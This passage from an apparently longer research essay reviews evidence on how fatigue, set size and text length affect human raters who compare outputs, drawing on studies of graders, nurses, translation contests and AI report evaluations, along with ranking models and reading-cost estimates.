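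Newer data suggest the effect is real but smaller. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 further rulings from the same setting, in which the share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. They included the cases at the end of each session and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. The first study treated postponed decisions as refusals, while the second left out 779 administrative postponements, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result. Meier and colleagues leave open whether fatigue, hunger or mood is responsible.

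Ranking outputs has no obvious default choice equivalent to refusing parole. Tired raters might leave the outputs in the order they appeared, call close pairs ties, or pick the longer report. Researchers looking for fatigue would have to decide in advance which of these to expect, because ratings from a long session will nearly always show some trend that could be mistaken for fatigue.

### Sixty assignments in a row

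Graders, like raters, read many responses to the same request. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied grades from a large American university that uses Canvas, a system for handing in and marking coursework. About 10 million grades given by people remained after they cleaned the data. After adjusting for differences between students and graders, they found that work a grader marked roughly 50th to 60th scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. That is about two points if an assignment's scores have a standard deviation of 10.

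Canvas sorts submissions by surname by default, so the students graded late might have differed from those graded early. But the gap between their scores was slightly larger, at 0.26 standard deviations, among graders whose order had little to do with surnames. Some graders also worked from Z to A, and their lower scores went to students with names early in the alphabet. This is fairly convincing evidence that order affects scores.

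It is less clear that the grading gets worse. Graders may become harsher because practice helps them spot mistakes, so Pei and colleagues also counted how often students asked for a regrade. The rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first ten, even after they adjusted for the score. They see this as a sign that grading quality fell and think fatigue is a likely cause, but they say confirming the cause would take laboratory experiments.

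The regrade figures have a weakness, however. When a grader changed a grade, the researchers ordered that submission by the time of its latest change. A successful complaint could therefore move a submission to the end of the queue, which would make late grading look worse than it was. The analysis also uses position in the queue instead of hours worked, so it doesn't distinguish a grader who marks 60 essays in an evening from one who marks them over a week with much more rest.

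### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The system assigns incoming calls in nearly random order. The researchers fixed their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, which is the safer choice, and to rely more on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

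One comparison was between nurses on two shifts that overlap in the early afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients. The other comparison was between busy runs of at least five calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

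The table shows how many times more likely the data were if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

| Comparison | More use of the nurse's usual rating | Higher urgency |
|---|---|---|
| End of one shift and start of another | 67 | 22 |
| Before and after a break | 26 | 48 |

These ratios are less decisive than they look because the statistical model allowed for a wide range of effects, including very large ones, and a small real effect can then count as evidence for no effect. The estimates are more useful. Nurses at the end of a shift gave urgency ratings 0.05 standard deviations higher than nurses who had just started, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as the 0.21 in the Canvas records is very unlikely.

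In the same data, the effect of time of day could easily have been mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson's team thinks the likely reason is that different patients call at different hours, partly because local clinics close. Call length was not a reliable sign of fatigue either, since calls were slightly longer just before a break than after it but slightly shorter among the nurses at the end of a shift.

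An earlier study of a similar helpline in Scotland, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019), reached the opposite conclusion after analyzing about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), the odds that a nurse made the cautious choice to send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break. Over ten calls, that would raise a 50% chance to 63%. Total workload during the shift made no significant difference. The Swedish comparison around breaks included about as many calls and found no such rise. It deserves somewhat more weight because the researchers had committed to their analysis beforehand.

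The Swedish study measured which way the nurses' decisions leaned but not whether they were right, which matters for raters. If a tired nurse overrated some calls and underrated others, the errors would cancel out in the average. The nurses also used software that guided them from symptoms to a rating, which may have kept their decisions steady.

Drift in standards could explain why graders changed over a sequence and nurses hardly did. A grader reads dozens of answers to one question and can't help comparing each with those before it, while a nurse's next caller has a different complaint and the software ties the rating to symptoms. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the two jobs together. If it is right, raters who score outputs one at a time need fixed reference examples more than extra rest. Drift does less harm to a ranking of four short answers, because a rater who has become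 harsher is equally harsh to all four.

### Rare errors

None of these studies counted how often tired people overlooked something, which is the main worry with long outputs. Psychologists have studied that question since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals during long watches. In experiments Norman Mackworth described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Many later experiments found a similar decline, now called the *vigilance decrement*.

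Some of the decline occurs because observers learn that signals are rare and want more evidence before reporting one. People can also miss more signals when they are rare, even without a long watch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If a rater is checking four legal memos that cite 20 court decisions each, and one of the 80 doesn't exist, the rater may look up 60 real decisions before reaching it. By then, the rater can reasonably expect the next one to be real too, and is tempted to stop looking them up. Better AI systems make it harder to keep checking, because they make fewer errors and raters come to expect fewer.

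The analogy is limited because the clock's double step is gone in a moment, while a citation stays on the page and the rater can read at any pace. Breast screening is a closer match, since trained readers examine still images at their own speed and fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a trial in 2016 with about 1.2 million women in England, in which two people read every batch of images. For half the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order so that the two would not be tired at the same point. If vigilance had faded much within a batch, the reversal should have led to more cancers being caught, but it made no significant difference. Expert readers may therefore sustain attention better than people watching a clock, at least over one batch, which is far shorter than a day of ranking reports.

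### People who rate AI outputs

Very few studies have directly measured fatigue in people who compare AI outputs. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group chose the better of two responses, another used a five-point scale, and the third used the method Du proposed, setting sliders for how strongly they supported and opposed each response. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

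This is weak evidence. With five people in a group, one or two who tire easily could produce the whole difference. Du doesn't define the rate, give a margin of error or say how long the sessions lasted. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who starts at 80% would fall to 48% after four hours, slightly worse than a coin toss. The decline may level off, or the figure may measure something else. The comparisons were also quick, averaging 38 to 53 seconds each, so they provide little evidence about someone who spends the same four hours on four pairs of reports.

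### How to isolate fatigue

A study of raters could separate the four changes by borrowing methods from studies of judges, graders and nurses. Each rater would get the tasks in a different random order, so that hard ones don't collect at the end. Raters should not be able to postpone a long task until after a break, because that could produce the artifact Glöckner described. The analysis should keep every task, including the last few before each break.

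The study also needs a measure of accuracy. Researchers could plant known errors in some outputs, then show each pair to half the raters in the first hour and to the other half in the last. Since both groups see the same pairs, differences between pairs can't explain why fewer raters catch an error late in the session. Including a few outputs with agreed scores at regular intervals would also reveal drift in the raters' scoring.

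Hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly judges the same pair twice, measure consistency. Du had annotators redo 10% of their items after a week, and the raters mentioned earlier repeated theirs after three days, but repeats that far apart can't measure changes within a session. When repeats fall within a session, raters may remember their first answer. One solution is to keep the gap between repeats constant. If raters contradict themselves more often on pairs repeated 30 minutes apart in the fourth hour than in the first, memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

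Breaks are the best way to tell fatigue from practice, because rest should undo fatigue but leave a rater's new skill mostly intact. Researchers should set the time and length of breaks at random, since raters who choose their own may stop when they are struggling. They should also record pauses directly. Andersson's team had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and raters may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. To test for boredom, researchers could have some raters switch to a different but equally demanding task instead of resting. If their accuracy recovers as much as that of the raters who rested, boredom is more likely than fatigue to have caused the decline.

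Such a study takes much more rating time when the outputs are long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments early in sessions and another 1,100 late. Those would take less than 28 hours in total at 45 seconds each, but 2,200 hours at an hour each. A company whose raters work in shifts could save some of that time by copying the Swedish design during ordinary work. When two shifts overlap, it could send the same pairs, some with planted errors, to raters finishing their shift and raters just starting theirs.

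## How agreement changes with the number and length of outputs

Raters can have too much to compare even in their first task of the day, before fatigue builds up. If large sets or long texts overload them, their verdicts should become less consistent as the number or length of outputs increases. Researchers usually check this by measuring agreement, but agreement is an imperfect measure because it also falls when outputs are close in quality or when raters want different things from them.

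### Five translations of one sentence

For years, raters in the WMT translation contest ranked five systems' translations of the same sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. They also saw the source sentence and a human translation for reference. Each ranking produced ten pairwise comparisons.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzed the 2010 contest, which covered eight language pairs. For any two translations, a rater could prefer either one or call a tie, and the organizers assumed that raters would agree by chance a third of the time. On that assumption, kappa averaged 0.494 between raters and 0.654 when one rater repeated a judgment. This means that two raters gave the same verdict on about 66% of pairs of translations, and raters repeated their own earlier verdict on about 77%.

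The organizers also hid the human translation among the five outputs to catch anyone clicking at random. Raters ranked it equal to or above the output it was compared with 96% of the time, so they agreed easily on many of these comparisons. Without those comparisons, kappa between raters was 0.439.

Agreement fell as sentences got longer. With the human translations left out, agreement was acceptable only for source sentences of up to about 10 words, while the median sentence had 20. For longer sentences, kappa dropped below 0.4, a conventional cutoff for "moderate" agreement. Bojar and colleagues advised the organizers to show fewer outputs at once, or to split long sentences into shorter segments and show each segment in context.

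When each text is about 20 words long, a rater comparing five translations with the source and the reference has about 140 words to read, and two of the translations may differ only in a verb ending. The four research reports from earlier are more than 80 times as long.

Ranking five translations at once may not have caused the low agreement. Bojar and colleagues took 63 sentences for which raters had ranked two Czech systems, and asked the main developer of each system to compare just those two translations without knowing which was which. The developers agreed on 35 of the 63, a kappa of 0.387. Four more people then judged the same sentences. Among all six, the average kappa between two people was only 0.407, and everyone gave the same answer for 24% of the sentences.

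Reducing the number of outputs from five to two did not visibly improve agreement. The two systems had different faults, and one wrote fairly grammatical Czech but often chose the wrong words. One developer was also more tolerant and accepted 15 sentences for which the other rejected both translations. Bojar and colleagues concluded that people had different preferences. But 63 sentences from one pair of systems is a small sample, and the earlier five-way rankings covered many pairs that were easier to tell apart.

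One of their examples suggests that a crowded screen causes mistakes. Two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into exactly the same Czech words. One rater ranked the two copies second and fifth, and in another ranking put them fifth and fourth. The sentence is only four words long, so length can't explain the mistake, and the rater would surely have noticed that the copies were identical if they had been the only two translations on the screen.

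### More careful raters

Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, repeated the five-way ranking with 37 translation students, using English-to-German outputs from the 2013 contest. Most of the contest's raters had been researchers who build translation systems.

| Raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa for one rater repeating a ranking |
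|---|---|---|
| Contest researchers | 0.457 | 0.649 |
| Translation students | 0.510 | 0.772 |

The students were more consistent with themselves than the researchers had been, but only slightly more consistent with each other. This would make sense if taking care removes mistakes but not differences of opinion. The students may also have remembered some of the repeated sentences, and they ranked a different sample from a wider range of systems, so the gap between the groups is only suggestive.

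Most of the students complained that translations of roughly similar quality were very hard to rank because they first had to decide which kinds of error were worse. The final rankings are consistent with this. The students and the researchers put the same system first and largely agreed on the bottom three, but disagreed more about the middle, where the systems were close.

### Length without a crowd

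Longer texts can lower agreement even when raters don't have to rank anything. In *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues, 2020), two professional translators for each direction marked errors in translations between English and German. Their agreement on the exact type of error at each word, measured by kappa, was 0.33 in one direction and 0.40 in the other, and it was lower in longer segments.

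The translators also recorded fewer mistranslations per word in long segments than in fairly short ones, although errors of all kinds became more frequent with length. Elbayad and colleagues suggest that long segments put more load on annotators, which makes it harder to mark everything. They also point out that long segments contain more clumsy phrasing, which makes it harder to tell whether a word is a mistranslation. Only the first explanation involves overlooked errors, which are the greater worry for someone checking a legal memo.

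In the 2019 contest, agreement fell as documents got longer but stopped falling for the longest ones, possibly because raters had started to enter safe scores.

### Why the contest dropped ranking

WMT stopped using five-way ranking as its official method in 2017. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) gives a history of the change and doesn't list overload among the reasons. A ranking shows which system is better but not whether any of them is good. The results also depended on which systems appeared together. A system lost more often if the organizers frequently paired it with the human translation, and gained from appearing beside a poor competitor.

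Under the new method, raters scored each translation on its own from 0 to 100. The organizers had tried both methods in 2016 and found that they ranked the systems in much the same order, so the switch provided absolute scores without changing the results much.

Scoring outputs separately did not fully remove the influence of the other outputs. To correct for harsh and lenient raters, the organizers converted each score to the number of standard deviations from the rater's own average. In an example from Knowles, if a rater's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 is average and becomes 0. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39. The correction is the same whether the second rater was harsher or received worse translations, so the quality of the other outputs in a set can change a result even when the number of outputs stays the same.

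### Packs of exam scripts

Exam researchers in England have had experts rank much longer texts. They wanted to know whether, say, a grade A in one year required the same quality of work as a grade A in another. *Techniques for monitoring the comparability of examination standards* (2007) describes the older method, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two students' scripts. A statistical model then places every script on one scale of perceived quality. In the usual form of the model, the chance that script A beats script B depends only on the distance between them:

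P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where a and b are the scripts' positions on the scale. A script one unit higher wins 73% of the time. Because the model takes account of which scripts each one faced, a script doesn't lose its place merely by meeting strong opponents, as a translation system could under a simple count of wins.

In 2005 Tom Bramley adapted the method so that judges ranked the scripts in a pack instead of comparing pairs, but he kept the same model. Ranking ten scripts gives 45 pairwise verdicts, which saves a great deal of time. According to Cambridge Assessment's *Summary of rank ordering and paired comparisons research*, Beth Black and Bramley argued in 2008 that this was a more valid use of expert judgment than the existing procedure for setting grade boundaries. In that procedure, each examiner compared scripts with a remembered idea of what an A looks like.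 *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English using a rank-ordering method* states that the advantage of ranking is that it removes this private standard, which may differ between examiners.

They argue that comparing scripts with each other works better than comparing them with a memory. That doesn't establish that a judge compares two scripts as well in a pack of ten as in a pair, which is an assumption of the shared model. A finished ranking also lacks the evidence needed to test that assumption. A confused judge who works in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and the contradiction shows up in the data. If the same judge ranks the three scripts, they have to go in some order, so the list looks consistent.

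Researchers can check overall judgments of scripts against the marks examiners have already given question by question. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* notes that the order of scripts from overall judgments has often not matched the order of their marks exactly. This has happened with various methods, so judging scripts in packs can't be the only reason.

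The early ranking studies by Bramley and Black mostly used papers with short answers, which a judge can compare question by question. Essays are closer to research reports. Walland and Benton (2026) explored marking essays by comparing pairs and by ranking in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*.

### Thirteen answers at once

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), six Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, selected after a trial round, ranked 13 short AI answers to each of 50 questions by dragging them into order. Each set took 5.8 minutes on average, or about 27 seconds per answer. Ranking 13 answers implies 78 pairwise comparisons, which leaves an average of four or five seconds for each, so the workers can't have made most of them deliberately.

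Koo and colleagues measured agreement with *rank-biased overlap*, which compares the top of two lists, then the top two places, the top three and so on, and gives most weight to the highest places:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (outputs shared by the two top-d lists / d)

Here d runs from 1 to 13 and p is 0.8, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first five places. The average score between workers was 0.54, which Koo and colleagues call a modest but reasonable consensus. Two random orders would score 0.31 on average, because they share an average of d/13 of their top d outputs, and two identical lists would score 0.95. The workers' average was therefore only about a third of the way from random to identical.

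Koo and colleagues acknowledge that ranking so many outputs is difficult and may have lowered the quality of the rankings, but their pairwise experiments don't show that smaller sets would have helped. When other workers chose between two answers at a time, the researchers turned the choices into rankings and got an overlap of 0.39, lower than for the lists of 13. The two figures are hard to compare because each worker in the second experiment judged only 15 different pairs per question, with some systems appearing several times and others not at all. A ranking built from so few choices would be unstable even if every choice were careful.

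### More options and closer options

Economists have varied the number of options more systematically. In a *choice experiment*, people choose among hypothetical products or policies, each described by a few features such as price and quality. From many choices, researchers estimate how much people value each feature and how much variation is unexplained, which they call error.

J. R. DeShazo and German Fermo reported in 2002 that this error first fell and then rose as the number of options increased. More features per option also made choices less consistent. A likely reason for the initial drop in error is that a third or fourth option gives people a better chance of finding one they clearly like. If raters behave the same way, choosing among four outputs could be easier than choosing between two, and the choice would start to get harder at some larger number.

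Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz, in work published in 2001, used a measure of complexity that combines the number of options with how close they are. It is called *entropy*:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the probability that someone picks a given option, and the sum covers all of them. For two equally attractive options, H is 0.69. For four it is 1.39, and for eight it is 2.08. But if one of four options would attract 85% of people and the others 5% each, H is only 0.59. By this measure, four outputs with an obvious winner make an easier choice than two that are evenly matched. Swait and Adamowicz found that the amount of error in people's choices varied with complexity, so a model that assumes constant error can misjudge what people want.

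The turning point in these experiments doesn't apply to long outputs. An option in a choice experiment takes seconds to read and its features are already laid out for comparison, while a rater with four ten-page memos has to find the features first. Extra memos probably start to do harm at a smaller number than extra rows in a table do, but no one has found that number.

### Rankings of long reports

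The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of AI research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, five experts ranked reports on scientific questions three at a time and, for some sets, also rated each report in detail. For the main results, two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, giving 600 pairs of reports. They agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. A tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as disagreement.

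The researchers add that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a preference earns half credit. That is inconsistent with 55% agreement, because half credit for all the remaining 45% of pairs would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if these cases earned full credit. In that case, about 28% of pairs had one tie and one preference, and the experts picked opposite winners in only 17%. Half credit would then give about 69%, close to the 71% that GDPval's graders reached under the same rule.

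Agreement depended strongly on which systems the researchers included in the count.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% |
| Three of different quality | 64.1% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |

The experts always saw three reports at a time, whichever pairs the researchers counted afterwards, so set size can't explain the gap between 73.1% and 55.3%. Reports of similar quality were harder to tell apart. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were far apart.

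The other dataset, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, is much larger, with 5,651 pairs of reports. Three of 16 experts judged each pair and couldn't call a tie. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.428. The researchers had kept the two best reports for each request, which made many of the choices close.

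Agreement also varied by subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The legal reports were presumably no shorter or easier to read than those on the arts, but experts can look up a point of law, while judging a report on a painter leaves more room for taste.

A rough comparison across these studies shows no simple decline with either length or set size.

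| What people compared | Outputs at once | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences, contest rankings (Bojar and colleagues) | 5 | 0.44 |
| Translated sentences, recheck of two systems (Bojar and colleagues) | 2 | 0.41 |
| Research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 2 | 0.43 |
| Research reports (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*) | 3 | About 0.33 |

The last figure is an estimate that assumes chance agreement of one third, as in the translation contest. It is lower than the figure for pairs of reports, possibly because a third report overloaded people. The difference could also arise because the experts who ranked three reports were allowed to declare ties, came from a different field or judged different systems. The similar figures for sentences and whole reports don't prove that length is harmless, since raters can agree on long reports because they all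 read only the first page.

### Overload, taste and close calls

A simple model shows why agreement alone can't identify overload. Suppose the outputs in a set vary in true quality with a standard deviation of s. Each rater perceives that quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of e, and prefers whichever output seems better. If the errors are independent and everything follows a normal distribution, two raters agree on a pair with probability

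1/2 + arcsin(r) / π, where r = s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1, r is 0.5 and the raters agree 67% of the time, which is within the range reported in studies of AI outputs. If long texts double the error, r falls to 0.2 and agreement to 56%. Both fall by the same amount if the error stays at 1 but the outputs become half as different. A developer who sees agreement drop after a new model release therefore can't tell from the drop alone whether the raters are struggling with longer answers or the answers are now closer in quality.

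A third possibility is that the judges have different tastes, which repeated judgments help to identify. Two lawyers who disagree because one values clarity and the other completeness should each give the same verdict next week, but if both are partly guessing, they will also contradict their own earlier verdicts.

In the translation contest, with the human translations left out, two raters disagreed on about 37% of pairs, and a single rater judging the same pair twice gave different verdicts about 27% of the time. This suggests that roughly 70% of the disagreement between raters would remain even if they all had the same taste. The true share may be higher, because raters who remember their earlier answers appear more consistent than they are.

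For AI responses, the best available figure is the 68% self-agreement in the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If each person had a settled preference and expressed it correctly 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they would match themselves in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. Two different people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. Disagreement on about three pairs in ten is therefore possible without any difference in taste at all.

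People who had first called one response much better stuck to that judgment in 34 of 46 cases (74%). Those who had called it slightly better did so in 17 of 29 (59%). This is consistent with close calls being less stable, but the groups are so small that the difference could be chance. The responses were also far shorter than research reports, so the test can't show how stable judgments of long texts would be.

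*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compared each expert's rankings with that expert's own detailed ratings and found differences in taste. One expert seemed to care most about whether a report was relevant and covered the subject, while another gave far more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Both are reasonable ways to judge a report, and more reading time wouldn't make the two experts agree.

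In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and a model judge had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only about 15% to 17% of the time. On questions they had written about their own research, they mostly called the difference subjective, while on less familiar subjects they were more willing to switch. Switching suggests an earlier mistake, while calling the difference subjective suggests a matter of taste, so the follow-up helps separate the two. But the experts could often see the model's reasoning, which may have led some of them to abandon correct answers.

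The distinction also affects how a developer should use the verdicts. The researchers behind the 5,651 pairs treat 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling for any model that predicts their experts' preferences. That would be too low if the disagreement were mostly error. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each expert finds it 83% of the time. Two experts then agree about 72% of the time, but the majority of three is right in

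0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 92%

of cases. The dataset uses the majority verdict as its label, so a model that always found the right answer would match 92% of the labels. If the experts differ in taste, there is no single right answer for the vote to recover, and collecting more verdicts only measures how many people hold each view.

None of these studies isolates the effect of overload. To do that, researchers could show some raters two reports alone and others the same two reports among six more. The quality gap between the two reports would be the same for both groups, and random assignment would give the groups a similar mix of tastes. If raters agreed less about that pair in the larger set, the six extra reports would be the likely cause. To study length, researchers could keep the number of reports fixed and add sound but unimportant material to both reports.

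### When a larger set still helps

A larger set of outputs may be worth having even if it makes raters less accurate, because it is more likely to contain an excellent one. The model above can also illustrate how these two effects trade off when a rater only has to pick the best output, though its numbers don't come from an experiment.

If true quality and rater error each have a standard deviation of 1 and average quality is 0, the variances add, so the scores the rater perceives have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output seems to be 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 above average. Only half of the variance in perceived scores comes from true quality, so on average only half of that lead is real, and the chosen output's expected quality is 0.73.

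With eight outputs, the highest draw averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the same steps give 1.01. The general formula is

expected quality of the pick = m / √(1 + e²)

where m is the average of the highest of k draws and e is the rater's error.

Now assume that the rater's error doubles to 2 with eight outputs, because each gets less attention. The expected quality falls to 1.42 / √5 = 0.64, which is worse than picking from four with the original error.

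| Set size (k) | Perfect rater | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

Doubling the error is a fairly harsh assumption. Eight outputs remain a better choice than four until the error reaches about 1.68. Suppose instead that the rater has a fixed amount of time, so each output in a set of eight gets half as much reading time as each in a set of four. If reading works like taking measurements, halving the time doubles the variance of the error, which raises its standard deviation only to 1.41. The expected quality of the pick is then 0.82, still better than with four. On this assumption, expected quality peaks at about nine outputs and falls to 0.79 by 16.

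However, reading a long text is often unlike taking measurements. A programmer who reads half of a code change misses whatever is in the other half, rather than getting a slightly less accurate view of the whole. A serious fault in the unread half can make the change worthless, so the error could grow much faster than the reading time shrinks.

If it does double, the programmer with eight attempts at one fix could raise the expected quality of the pick from 0.64 to 0.73 by deleting four at random before reading any and spending the time on the rest. Running the tests first and deleting the attempts that fail should work even better.

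## Rankings, pairs, ratings and checklists

Besides showing fewer outputs, a developer can try to make the rater's job easier by asking a different question. The table lists five common answer formats.

| Format | What the rater does | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Puts all the outputs in order | How far apart they are, and whether any is good |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two, usually many times | How good either one is |
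| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of a small group | The order of the ones in between |
| Separate ratings | Scores each output on its own | Which of two outputs with the same score is better |
| Checklist (rubric) | Answers fixed questions about each output and adds up the points | Anything the questions don't cover |

In best-worst choice, the reader picks the best and worst outputs in a group. With four outputs, those two answers settle five of the six pairs, because the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. A rubric for the lease memos might give two points for mentioning the notice clause and subtract three for an invented court decision.

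### From verdicts to scores

Developers usually convert pairwise choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a positive number, its strength s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Exam researchers use this model for scripts, writing s as e^a. A program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

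The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, an output's chance of being next is its share of the remaining strength. For three outputs,

P(A, then B, then C) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C)) × s(B) / (s(B) + s(C))

Suppose memos A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. In pairs, A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. The chance that a rater ranks them A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 38%. The two models give the same probabilities for any single pair. For example, A also ranks above B 67% of the time under Plackett-Luce.

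Unlike a ranking, separate choices between pairs of three outputs can go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If a rater makes the three choices independently, the chance of this is 18%.

### Why 28 pairs are not 28 pieces of evidence

A ranking of eight outputs implies 28 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Suppose a rater puts three equally good memos, A, B and C, in random order. If A is above B, the chance that A is also above C is 2/3 instead of 1/2, because A is probably near the top.

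With eight equally good outputs, A's number of wins in a random ranking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. The variance is 5.25, compared with 1.75 for seven independent coin tosses. A's win rate from one ranking is therefore as uncertain as a win rate from 7 / 3, or about 2.3, independent comparisons. For k outputs, the variance is (k + 1) / 3 times as large as it would be for independent pairs. Anyone who counts the 28 pairwise verdicts as separate evidence will be far too confident in the result.

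Plackett-Luce avoids this double counting because it models the ranking as seven successive choices. It still can't correct a rater's misreading, and collecting the pairs separately can't either if the rater judges them from memory. Verdicts from other raters are better evidence.

### The cost of reading eight outputs

Suppose each of eight outputs has length L, and the rater rereads both outputs for every pair. Comparing all 28 pairs then means reading 56L, while a single ranking means reading only 8L.

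Sorting reduces the number of pairs. In a *merge sort*, the rater first compares the outputs two by two, which takes four comparisons. The rater then merges the ordered groups by repeatedly comparing the best remaining output from each. Merging the four pairs into two groups of four takes up to six comparisons, and merging those into one list takes up to seven, for a total of at most 17 pairs, or 34L. A *knockout* finds a winner with seven pairs, or 14L, in rounds of four, two and one, but it doesn't rank the other outputs.

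The times below are for 3,000-word reports at 238 words a minute. The last column assumes that each rereading takes a quarter as long as the first.

| Method | Pairs | Reading | Time | Time with quick rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | – | 8L | 1 hour 41 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Knockout | 7 | 14L | 2 hours 56 minutes | 2 hours |
| Merge sort | up to 17 | up to 34L | 7 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 3 minutes |
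| All pairs | 28 | 56L | 11 hours 46 minutes | 4 hours 12 minutes |

The first three numerical columns are unfair to pairs, because they assume that a rater can rank eight reports after reading each one once, but forgets everything between one pair and the next. If the rater who makes a single ranking goes back to every report twice, the reading comes to 24L, well above the cost of a knockout. In general, the reading for pairs is

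8L + f × (number of appearances − 8) × L

where f is the length of a rereading as a share of the first reading. With perfect memory, f is 0 and every method costs 8L. But a low f may just mean that the rater is reusing a faded impression.

The order of the pairs also affects how much the rater has to remember. If the winner of each comparison meets the next unread report, there are still only seven pairs, and one report in each is fresh in the rater's mind. But an early favorite must then survive many comparisons. Suppose the rater picks the better report 80% of the time, which would produce the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. In a knockout, the best of eight reports must win three comparisons in a row, which happens 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. If the winner stays on and the order is random, the best report finishes first only 42% of the time. A single mistake matters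 less when the rater compares all pairs, because the best report can lose once and still have the most wins.

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, timed people who judged eight short AI texts in four formats. On average, comparing all 28 pairs took 61 minutes, choosing the best and worst texts took 38, judging texts against yes-or-no criteria took 33, and rating each text separately took 26. People who compared all pairs were shown seven times as much text as those who gave separate ratings, but took only 2.3 times as long. This is probably partly because they remembered the texts, but some participants also skimmed because the same texts kept reappearing. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the process tedious or exhausting.

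The times are a rough guide at best, because Popp and colleagues had five people per format, and the best-worst group judged two broad qualities while the others judged ten. GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last on average in all four formats, so the quickest format was enough to identify the top and bottom models in this small test.

### Marking translations separately and side by side

Comparing pairs takes more reading, so it should produce better judgments in return. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators. In separate marking, translators saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity. In side-by-side marking, they did the same with two translations on the screen. In the plain choice, they only said which translation was better, or that the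 two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for all segments and for the shortest and longest thirds.

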